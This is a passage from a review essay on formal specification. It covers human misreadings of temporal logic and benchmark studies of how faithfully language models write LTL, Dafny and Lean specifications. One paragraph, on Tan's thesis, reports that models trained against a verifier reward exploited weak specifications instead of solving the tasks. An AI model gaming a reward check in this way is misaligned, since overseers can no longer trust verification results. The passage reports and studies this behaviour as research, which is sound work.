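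Formalising also lost part of the intent. One requirement was that the robot should listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it should stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which only requires the feedback to stop once the robot detects speech, so a robot that never listens satisfies it.

FRET's automatic checks found further problems, including many missing assumptions about the system's initial state. They also found that a requirement for the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk conflicted with others that made it use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The researchers proposed a correction but didn't report whether it resolved the conflict.

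### Bugs in systems with proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the layer connecting the verified code to the network, the disk and other resources.
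- Three were in the verification tools. One of them could make IronFleet's build tool accept any program if the prover crashed.
- Two were in specifications.

Most of the 11 were false domain assumptions. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates using a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

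An omission in IronFleet's specification shows how intent can stay unclear even among experts. If a client gets no reply, it resends its request, so the server has to recognise repeats. Otherwise a request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet's program did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability, the property they had proved, differently. Fonseca and colleagues had initially missed the omission when reading the specification.

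Chapar's specification had a simpler bug. A check was supposed to confirm that anyone who can see a post can also see its photo, but it tested the post twice, so it always succeeded. Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave, though each would have let a faulty program pass.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which are the most difficult part of such systems and the part the proofs covered. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, but they warn against comparing bug counts directly because the unverified systems are large products with many more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objected that the useful comparison is with other techniques given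 the same resources.

### How much comes from asking what a sentence means

Many engineers think formalising helps mainly because it makes them ask questions. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, the industrial partner said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours clarifying requirements with their dressing expert, but they didn't count how many points this settled.

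NASA's studies partly support this explanation. The team found three of the seven major problems on the space station while restating the requirements, before any proof or automatic check. At least 17 of Cassini's 37 issues, the undocumented assumptions and imprecise terms, also came to light during restatement. But the team needed a proof or a tool to find the station's other four major problems. Easterbrook and colleagues considered the problems that checking exposed in the bus study more serious than those found while formalising, and doubted that anyone would have found them at that stage without formal methods.

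It is harder to tell whether anyone needed formal logic to raise these questions. The people who formalised NASA's requirements were outsiders who didn't share the requirements writers' assumptions and "questioned everything". Some of the issues they raised were their own misunderstandings, which the writers had to filter out. Outsiders who spent two months reading the same pages without writing a formula might have asked many of the same questions. Another team had already noticed that the requirements for the bus didn't give the order of recovery actions, and the project had fixed this before the formal study reported it. Cassini's logical error was also first found by close reading.

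The four conflicting tables are better evidence for formality. Four people can each feel sure what a sentence means and never discover that they disagree, but the disagreement becomes visible once each of them writes a truth table. Since a truth table was enough to reveal it, any notation precise enough to rule out a second reading may have the same benefit.

Without comparison groups, these case studies can't separate the effect of the logic from that of extra attention. They also can't show how many problems remained, and a team that found nothing would have less reason to publish. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) reviewed four of their own case studies and judged FRET suitable for eliciting and understanding requirements. However, Farrell also co-wrote the papers on FRET's probabilistic extension and the dressing robot.

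The few comparisons available don't isolate the effect of asking what the requirements meant. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) summarises one in which one team used model checking and another used testing on the flight control logic of a Lockheed Martin drone. Model checking found 12 errors with 40% of the total effort, while testing found none with the other 60%. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* lists all 12 as confirmed, from checks of 62 properties. This is strong evidence for model checking on that design. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, but they planted the errors in the rover's software, so unclear requirements played no part.

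To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of outsiders the same requirements, time and access to the requirements' authors, and ask only one group to write formulas. Without knowing which group had raised each issue, the authors would then judge whether it revealed a real gap between the document and what they wanted.

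## Experiments on people reading formal specifications

If a language model writes the formulas, engineers can skip the careful rereading that formalising by hand requires. Someone still has to judge whether each formula matches what stakeholders want, and several experiments have tested how well people can do this.

### Judging the rules for a simulated robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a temporal logic whose formulas can include measurements and time limits. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. For each question, participants saw a map and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

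- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

A specification that a losing plan can satisfy is too weak. Here is a made-up example in simplified notation:

```
always:       the blue robot avoids the red player
eventually:   the blue robot is at the flag
```

Blue can win under these rules by reaching the flag and carrying it home. But a robot that reaches the flag and stays there also obeys the rules, and then blue loses. Someone who stops after finding one winning plan will wrongly answer "valid".

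Each participant judged 30 specifications, which came in three formats. One was the raw formula. Another replaced the symbols with English words and gave each condition its own line, indented to show the structure. The third arranged the conditions as a decision tree.

Mean accuracy was 45%, and the format made no significant difference, even though participants tended to prefer the English version. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain the errors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", so length can't fully explain them either.

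The score expected by chance depends on how people guess. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 50%. On average, the participants did better than random guessing and slightly worse than always answering "valid".

### Accepting what should be rejected

Most of the participants' answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all of them. This bias is bad in a reviewer because accepting a weak specification means a later proof will certify the wrong thing, while rejecting a good one only wastes some time.

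Part of the gap could come from the scoring. Participants who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, while those who recognised a valid specification could not lose credit this way. But other studies show signs of the same bias. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with only two possible answers, in which some groups also seemed to find it harder to recognise that a sequence of events breaks a formula than that it satisfies one. An earlier study of Z, another specification language, also found the bias.

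Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored modestly higher. Thirteen rated at least 4 out of 5 for familiarity, after the researchers lowered some self-ratings. (Some people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.) These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If they are typical, a project can't use its experts' confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

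### Asking people to show their work

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) at the same MIT laboratory tried to improve people's judgement through active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They had 55 participants judge rules for a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants answered either valid or invalid, so random guessing would score 50%.

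Participants in two groups had to draw routes before they could answer. They had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, but only one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
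| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between groups were not significant. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. Even so, the best group misjudged a third of the specifications after spending twice as long on them.

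A losing route that the specification allows proves the specification invalid, but three winning routes prove little, because a fourth might lose. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than participants who rightly rejected it. Some people therefore reached the right answer by finding a losing route that the specification forbade.

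Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards accepting. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. The bias may depend partly on the three-answer format, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect it.

One participant avoided the trap by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

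### Misreadings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the language itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied this in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a system's behaviour as an endless sequence of steps. They started the project after two of them noticed a mistake in a research talk's introduction to LTL that the speaker and the rest of the audience had missed. Over two years they tested three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

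The table lists four misreadings from this research, each with a sequence of events that distinguishes it from the formula's actual meaning. The first three formulas don't begin with "always", so they describe the sequence from its first step.

| Formula | Mistaken reading | Sequence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| red until blue | Red stays on unless blue comes on | Red stays on for ever and blue never comes on. The formula forbids this, because "until" requires blue to come on eventually |
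| if red, then red three steps later | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | Red is off at step 1, on at step 2 and off from then on. The formula allows this, because it restricts only what follows if red is on at step 1 |
| motor on until arrived | The motor stops when the robot arrives | The robot arrives and the motor keeps running. The formula allows this, because it says nothing about the motor after arrival |
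| eventually (red, and from the next step always not red) | Red is on exactly once | Red is on, off, on again, then off for ever. The formula allows this, because the last time red is on satisfies it |

About half of the 57 students in one class misread "until" in the way the first row shows. Four of the researchers misread the formula in the second row, although each researcher saw only three of the five formulas in that part of the test.

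Everyday English probably encourages the misreading about the motor. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares the motor with a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full. People don't usually take that to mean the robot will leave the moment the battery is full, but most would expect a motor that runs "until" arrival to stop then.

With the last three formulas, the reader believes the specification is stricter than it is, and so would approve a specification that is too weak even after reading it carefully.

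The 29 researchers gave wrong answers 15% of the time when they translated formulas into English and 28% when they wrote formulas. The students were wrong about 23% and 47% of the time. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later found that five more groups also had more difficulty writing formulas than translating them. Three of these groups also answered questions about a version of LTL for finite sequences.

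| Group | Wrong when judging one sequence | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on an AI course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

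The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and the researchers had only 15 minutes at first, so the table doesn't show that students know more than researchers. But every group did better at reading formulas than at writing them. This is some reason to let a machine write the formula and a person read it.

I think this reason is weaker than it looks. A person can describe "red until green" as "red is on until green is on", which sounds correct whatever she thinks "until" means. The participants in the robot experiments had to work out everything a formula allows, which is also harder than describing it.

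People still make these mistakes in practice exercises. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users of an online tutor answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common misconception, assuming an "always" that wasn't in the formula, accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. These percentages partly reflect the tutor's design, since it builds wrong options from known misconceptions and gives users more questions of the kind they get wrong.

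### Reviewing what a model wrote

Most recent studies of machine-written specifications don't measure whether reviewers catch errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in ACSL, a specification language for C programs, rated specifications for functions from 14 software projects. They rated the specifications from SpecSyn, a tool based on a language model, about as highly as the reference specifications. The ratings alone can't show whether the tool's specifications were just as good or the students couldn't tell the difference.

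Ten participants in *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) assessed behavioural specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations. They left 105 comments, of which 64 pointed to possible problems, and every participant raised at least three. People can therefore find things to object to in a model's specification when it is in structured English, but the number of objections doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

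*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gave seven master's students Dafny tasks to complete with and without a model's help. The tasks came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students didn't have to rely on their own judgement of it.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested this more directly in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, using regular expressions, which are patterns that specify which text a program should accept. Fifty people with programming experience read a description in English and either chose the matching pattern from four candidates or answered that none matched. Depending on the problem, between 22% and 62% answered correctly.

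A generative AI tool had written the candidate patterns. On the problem about calendar dates, none of the four was right, but 32 of the 50 participants chose one. The most popular, with 19 votes, accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. None of the 13 participants who said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions got both this problem and the hardest one right.

Another 50 people chose among policies that specify who may view or change a document, a student's grade or a computer system. Between 40% and 46% picked the right policy, while random guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time. The researchers kept these policies short, but real ones can cover hundreds of roles.

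None of these studies planted errors in Lean theorems or Dafny contracts and counted how many the reviewers found. That experiment would be fairly easy to run, and we would learn much more about review from it than from another set of ratings.

### From toy tasks to real reviews

The 45% and 65% figures are not estimates of how often professional reviewers get specifications right. Only 13 participants in the first robot experiment and seven in the second were rated highly familiar with formal methods, and even people who know formal methods rarely check specifications by hand this way. Participants had no model checker and no experience of the system. A wrong answer cost them 67 cents in the first experiment and two dollars in the second. In studies of Z that Siu and colleagues summarise, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, so veteran engineers might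 be considerably more accurate.

Other differences make real reviews harder. Real specifications are longer, and their reviewers often don't have an agreed statement of what stakeholders want. In the robot games, everybody knew the goal was to win, and the researchers could have written that goal as a formula and had a computer check each specification against it. The experiments therefore tested whether people can work out what a specification allows. They didn't test whether people know what they want, which is the part of validation that no computer can do.

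But the results are strong enough that anyone who says formal specifications are easy for people to understand should have to provide evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than the authors.

It may be better to let a computer work out what the formula allows and ask people to judge particular cases. In the later LTL study, every group made the fewest mistakes when judging a single sequence. People who judged example strings also did much better on the two hardest regular-expression problems than people who only read the patterns. But Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, warn that people often label examples incorrectly too.

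## How faithfully language models write formal specifications

The number of faulty specifications that language models write matters if reviewers miss many of them. Researchers counted 27 of 76 specifications as correct in one experiment and 159 of 161 in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in the texts and models, but some comes from how researchers judge correctness.

### From a sentence to a checked formula

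Most systems that turn English into formulas work in roughly the same way. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, describe one for small models that a company can run on its own computers:

1. An engineer enters requirements in English. The program adds similar requirements, with their formulas, as examples.
2. The language model writes a candidate formula in linear temporal logic (LTL).
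3. A parser checks the syntax. If the formula is malformed, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
4. A solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, the program reports which ones conflict, and the model or the engineer repairs them.

In systems that produce verified programs, the model also writes a program and usually a proof. A verifier such as Dafny or Lean checks them and returns error messages to guide repairs.

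These loops can only repair errors that a machine can detect. Given just a prompt, the largest of the four models that Andresel and colleagues tried wrote valid syntax for 95.7% of 70 requirements but the expected meaning for only 68.5%. (Adding the grammar of LTL to the prompt made things worse, lowering the figures to 57.1% and 34.2%.) Their example of a requirement that no checker can settle is "every request is followed by a grant", which has at least three readings:

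```
Same step:     always( request → grant )
Next step:     always( request → next grant )
Some day:      always( request → next eventually grant )
```

All three formulas parse, none contradicts itself, and a programmer could prove a program correct against any of them. Andresel and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully evaluate a translation's meaning, because informal requirements have no authoritative correct translation.

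### Ways of scoring a specification

Researchers who want a score anyway need a stand-in for what the user meant. They have used four:

| Method | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The specification accepts outputs known to be right | A specification that accepts everything passes |
| Altered outputs or buggy programs | The specification rejects outputs known to be wrong | It misses mistakes that nobody thought to generate |
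| Proof of equivalence | The specification means the same as a reference specification | The reference may be faulty, or follow another reading |
| Human judgement | Experts think the formula matches the text | It is slow, and people overlook weak specifications |

Endres and colleagues combined the first two. They called a postcondition correct if the benchmark's own solution satisfied it on every test. To measure its strength, they had language models write many programs for the same description, kept the ones that failed a test, and counted how many the postcondition rejected. GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the problems, and its correct postconditions rejected up to 81% of the buggy programs on average.

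One of their exercises shows why both numbers are necessary. The task is to replace each space in a text with an underscore, and each run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. When asked for a full postcondition, GPT-4 wrote one that forbids two underscores in a row. That is too strict, because two spaces in a row should become two underscores. When asked to capture just one aspect of the task, GPT-4 required only that the output contain no spaces. This is correct but very weak, since a program that always returns an empty text satisfies it.

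Dafny postconditions are harder to score because they can contain phrases like "for every number", which a computer can't check by running them. In 2024, Lahiri got round this by having Dafny try to prove the postcondition for one particular input and output at a time. His main example is the shared-elements specification, which requires every number in the output to be in both inputs and to appear only once. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it even when the inputs share numbers.

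```
Inputs:   [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10]

Output    Should it pass?    Does it pass?
[4,5]     yes                yes
[6]       no                 no
[4]       no                 yes
[5]       no                 yes
```

The specification scored 0.6 out of 1 because some of the altered outputs still satisfied it. It allows a number in the output only if both lists contain it, but doesn't require every number in both lists to be there. Changing one "if ... then" to "if and only if" fixes this.

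Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. For example, the reviewers had correctly marked the keep-one version of "remove duplicates" as wrong. But the tool found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so it would usually accept a million. The tool also found mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

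Dafny can do a similar check without altered outputs. When one method calls another, Dafny uses the called method's postcondition, not its code, to verify the caller. A test asserting that the result is [4,5] therefore fails to verify if the postcondition also allows [4]. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* reports that such tests effectively reveal incomplete postconditions.

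These scores depend on the tests, because a specification can reject every altered output and still allow nonsensical outputs for an input the tests omit. Lahiri was also wary of the third method, equivalence to a reference, because a specification missing one clause fails just as completely as one that constrains nothing.

### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, contains 161 short programming problems adapted from HumanEval, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A system has to write its own specification from the description, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem.

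In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the benchmark. Whenever a system couldn't prove an equivalence, it had to report whether it had simply failed, one of the specifications was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description.

The systems found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Four problems were impossible because of their fixed parts, and one of these also had a faulty reference. One effectively requires a proof of the Collatz conjecture, and another depends on whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Another 13 references were fair readings of the description, but none of Claude's specifications matched them. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark. An earlier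 automated test had flagged only 18 problems.

In the next table, a problem counts as a success if any of a system's attempts succeeded. Claude had an extra run in which it could write up to four specifications per problem.

| System | Specification judged valid (of 161) | Proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | Judged valid, references without a known fault (of 80) | Proved equivalent, same 80 |
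|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 | 63 | 44 |

The first column should be read with caution because the AI systems themselves judged which specifications were valid. A fresh copy of the model that wrote a specification compared it with the reference, and the specification counted as valid if the copy proved the two equivalent, called both defensible, or found fault only with the reference. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its arguments reliable. The CLEVER team, however, reviewed only the findings about its own references, not the specifications that the models had written. When Claude later tried to write programs for its own specifications, it sometimes found defects that the comparison had missed.

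The last two columns give a range that depends less on trust. On the 80 problems where the reference has no known fault, Lean confirmed that 65 of Claude's specifications (81%) meant the same as the reference, and Claude judged 78 (98%) to be valid. With one attempt and a simple prompt, the figures were 58 (73%) and 70 (88%). The true rate for short, clearly described tasks is probably between the confirmed and judged rates.

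When Sosso and colleagues gave the systems example inputs and outputs, along with guidelines on matters such as unusual inputs, the number of Claude's specifications judged valid rose from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. The researchers then asked Claude to write a specification for every admissible reading of the 105 problems where it hadn't matched the reference with the guidelines. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 matched the reference. One description asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether single-digit months are acceptable, so even a model highly skilled in Lean can't tell which answer the benchmark's author preferred.

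People and models also made different mistakes. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 had errors in how the writer encoded an idea in Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the writer meant "if P, then Q". A made-up specification such as "the list is non-empty and the output is its largest number" can't be true for an empty list, so no program satisfies it on every input. Missing brackets caused another 12. Claude almost never made encoding errors. Its errors were nearly all about meaning, mostly constraints that it left out, and the guidelines cut them from ten to two. If that pattern holds elsewhere, language models will reduce encoding errors more than omissions.

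The audit also directly tests how well a proof exposes a bad specification. In the step where the systems wrote programs to meet the references, Claude produced a program and a valid proof for 34 of the 81 flawed problems (80 with faulty references and one with a faulty helper function). It succeeded more often when the fault made the specification weaker, on 13 of 17 such problems compared with 21 of the other 64. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so the proof can succeed without revealing the fault.

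Even the proof of equivalence has a loophole. CLEVER's theorem has this form, where P and Q are the two specifications:

```
for every program f:
    (f satisfies P on every input)  ↔  (f satisfies Q on every input)
```

If P and Q are each impossible for any program to satisfy on every input, both sides of the equivalence theorem are false for every program f, so the theorem is true even if P and Q specify completely different things. Two of Claude's 67 equivalence proofs were like this. Comparing the specifications input by input would remove most of the problem.

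Models may have seen CLEVER during training, because it has been public since early 2025. But a model that had memorised the references would have copied their faults, and these systems mostly rejected them. Sosso and colleagues compiled the list of 81 flawed problems using only Claude's verdicts, but at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi also found the reference at fault on 77 of them.

### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

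Many evaluations report how often the verifier accepts what a model writes, without comparing it with a reference. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what the verifier had checked. They reproduced another team's system, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it, and translates it to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten samples for each of HumanEval's 164 problems.

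| | Share |
|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the sample | 99.1% of all samples |
| It contained any postcondition | 5.3% of accepted samples |
| A postcondition referred to a separately stated specification | 1.9% of accepted samples |

On two harder benchmarks, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the samples, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples referred to a separate specification.

The prompt probably explains most of this. Its example was a method with no postcondition, followed by a list of expected results, and the model copied that pattern. Dafny assumes these expected results are true during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. It still proved that the programs would terminate and were well formed, but most of them didn't state what the output should be. The 99.1% verification rate therefore doesn't mean that 99.1% of the programs were proved to do the task, although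 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's basic tests.

The 1.9% isn't an estimate of how many proofs were meaningful, either. The check looks only at names. It asks whether some postcondition mentions a function or predicate (a named condition) that the specification file defines. A method that doubles a number and has the postcondition "output = 2 × input" fails the check, although nothing is wrong with it. And some worthless specifications pass. Take these two versions of a method that should return the largest number in a list:

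```
Version 1:  MaxCorrect(list, m) means "m is the largest number in the list"
            method Max(list) returns m       (no postcondition)

Version 2:  MaxCorrect(list, m) means "m ≥ 0"
            method Max(list) returns m       postcondition: MaxCorrect(list, m)
```

Version 1 fails the check because the method never uses the good definition. Version 2 passes, and so does a program that returns 0 for [5,3,7].

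Vempaty and colleagues also have a stricter system of their own, which rejects any component that fails the check. They used it to write Rust programs for two benchmarks, then ran hidden tests on the samples in which every component had a proof. On the first benchmark, 124 of 1,080 samples failed (11.5%), and on the second, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Weak or wrong specifications are likely causes, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests themselves could also produce these failures.

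Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification, because a model may write a correct program with a postcondition that barely constrains it. On the second benchmark, 1,316 samples had a proof and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then compared each sample's precondition with a reference and ran its postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 samples (41%) passed all of these checks. Some of the other 781 may have failed because their precondition was reasonable but differed from the reference, as in CLEVER. Even so, a programmer who used these specifications to check a later version of the code would often get less protection than the test results suggest.

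Weak specifications do more damage when training rewards a system for exploiting them. Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes training models to write Dafny programs using the verifier's result as the reward. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a further round of training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

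### Requirements from engineering documents

HumanEval's problems are self-contained and a few lines long. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested translation into LTL on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for pointing the craft at the sun and one for managing its thrusters. It compared these requirements with the sentences in standard academic benchmarks, such as "Once red, the light cannot become green next."

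| | Academic benchmarks | Spacecraft requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, roughly words) | 15.3 | 43.7 |
| Share with at least two layers of nested logic | 9.8% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy of three existing tools using GPT-4o | about 90–96% | 55–65% |
| Accuracy of the new tool, Req2LTL | about 95–97% | 88.4% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got 49 of the 112 right. It recognised 98.5% of the individual conditions, so most of its errors came from combining them. Req2LTL has the model break each sentence into a tree of small parts, and an ordinary program then assembles the formula by fixed rules. Similarly, Mavridou and colleagues noticed in one of their own projects that translating vague requirements into FRET's restricted English first gave more accurate formulas than translating them directly into temporal logic.

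Industrial text is therefore harder for the same tools, though the two accuracy rows aren't quite comparable. The academic score requires the formula to match the reference exactly, while two experts judged the spacecraft formulas by their meaning. Those experts also had to settle on one right answer for sentences with several. One requirement says that when two navigation modules are in use, the attitude angle shall be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. In shortened form, the two formulas are:

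```
GPT-4o:     always( (dual and not single and not gps) → angle = average )
Reference:  always( dual → ( angle = average until (single or gps) ) )
```

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong because it lacks the reference formula's "until". In LTL, "until" requires the second condition to happen eventually, so the reference is false for a spacecraft that always uses both modules correctly but never gets its GPS signal back. The English requirement allows this case, and so does GPT-4o's formula. Two annotators and a senior engineer had approved the reference. The dataset is confidential, so outsiders can't check the other 62 formulas marked wrong for similar problems.

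Besides length and nesting, missing context makes requirements hard to formalize. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 76 requirements from satellite software that searches for the sun. One requires the satellite to change mode once its rotation on every axis has stayed below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. The software tracks this with a counter called dwCount, but a reader can learn that only from an interface table elsewhere in the document. Other variables have nearly identical names, such as flagSP and flagSPS. A model can't write a usable formula from the requirement alone, however well it interprets the wording.

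The researchers built a dictionary that links engineering phrases to variables, partly from older projects and with help from aerospace engineers. They also wrote templates that force the model to state the mode, condition and timing of each requirement. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Set-up | Correct (of 76) |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27 |
| Best existing tool | 46 |
| Dictionary, no templates | 41 |
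| Templates, no dictionary | 53 |
| Dictionary and templates | 67 |

The dictionary and templates help a lot, but part of the improvement comes from the engineers who checked the dictionary. They did some of the translation before the model was given the sentence.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Each model made five attempts at each of 15 requirements from seven real specification documents, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand. About three quarters were right. On the first attempt, the best model, GPT-5.2, was right 83% of the time and the worst, GPT-5 mini, 63%. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 times). In 23 cases, the formula could be true while the system broke the requirement.

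The hardest requirement for the models was one that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated only medium. It permits manual override except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO. Just 5 of 30 attempts were right. A typical wrong answer was:

```
always( (automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) → next override_permitted )
```

This formula resembles the English sentence, but it specifies only when override must be permitted. During EMCON, the part before the arrow is false, so the formula holds even if the system permits override, which the requirement was meant to rule out. Another requirement said that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often formalised only one of these rules, and got the requirement right in 8 of 30 attempts. On a requirement rated hard, which spelled out what to retry and when to stop, all 30 attempts were right.

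Fifteen requirements are too few for a precise error rate, and nobody has published results for the newest models on the spacecraft requirements. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes with nested logic, but they still can't determine what dwCount counts without being given the table. Req2LTL's 13 remaining errors came from vague or incomplete sentences, such as one that required an action "as soon as possible". The tool translated this as "eventually", but the engineers had meant the next step. Experts corrected all 13 within ten minutes using a diagram of the tool's interpretation, but they already knew the intended meaning of the requirements.

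### Requirements missing from the description

All of these experiments start from a written description of what the system should do, and the score measures how well the formula matches that description or the accompanying tests. If the writer forgot a requirement, it is usually missing from the reference and the tests too, so omitting it doesn't lower a model's score, and adding it may, because the specification then no longer matches the reference.

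Such a score would not detect requirements missing from the original specification. For example, a flawless translation of Mars Polar Lander's flight software specification into temporal logic would have received a perfect score, even though that specification lacked the sentence about the leg sensors.

Descriptions of short coding tasks omit small details, mostly about unusual inputs. When Sosso and colleagues classified the differences between Claude's specifications and defensible references, 73 of 142 concerned which inputs a program should accept, such as whether it should accept an empty list or a negative number. But a task like sorting a list has no operators, no hardware and no one whose safety depends on it, so its description can leave out little else. A model's success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that it can write a faithful specification for a robot that helps people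 get dressed.

The best evidence that models can supply unwritten requirements comes from bugs in real software. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions for methods in large Java projects with known past bugs. The postconditions caught 64 of these bugs (one in eight, according to Lahiri), including some that Daikon, an older tool for inferring program properties, had missed. One method was supposed to return a line with its direction reversed, but it kept only about ten digits of precision, which caused errors far from the origin. Without seeing the bug report, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring the new direction to equal the exact opposite of the old one, and the buggy method failed it.

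The method's description didn't mention precision, so in a sense GPT-4 recovered a missing requirement. But anyone who knows geometry would agree that reversing a line shouldn't change its angle. Other requirements depend on particular people and places, such as whether a bank needs to handle adjustable-rate loans or whether a robot should pause when somebody moves. To test how models handle these, researchers could remove a sentence from a real requirements document and check whether the model's specification restores it. A sensible engineer would often ask somebody what was needed, but benchmarks like CLEVER don't let the model ask anyone.

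## Whether language models notice and ask about what is unclear or missing

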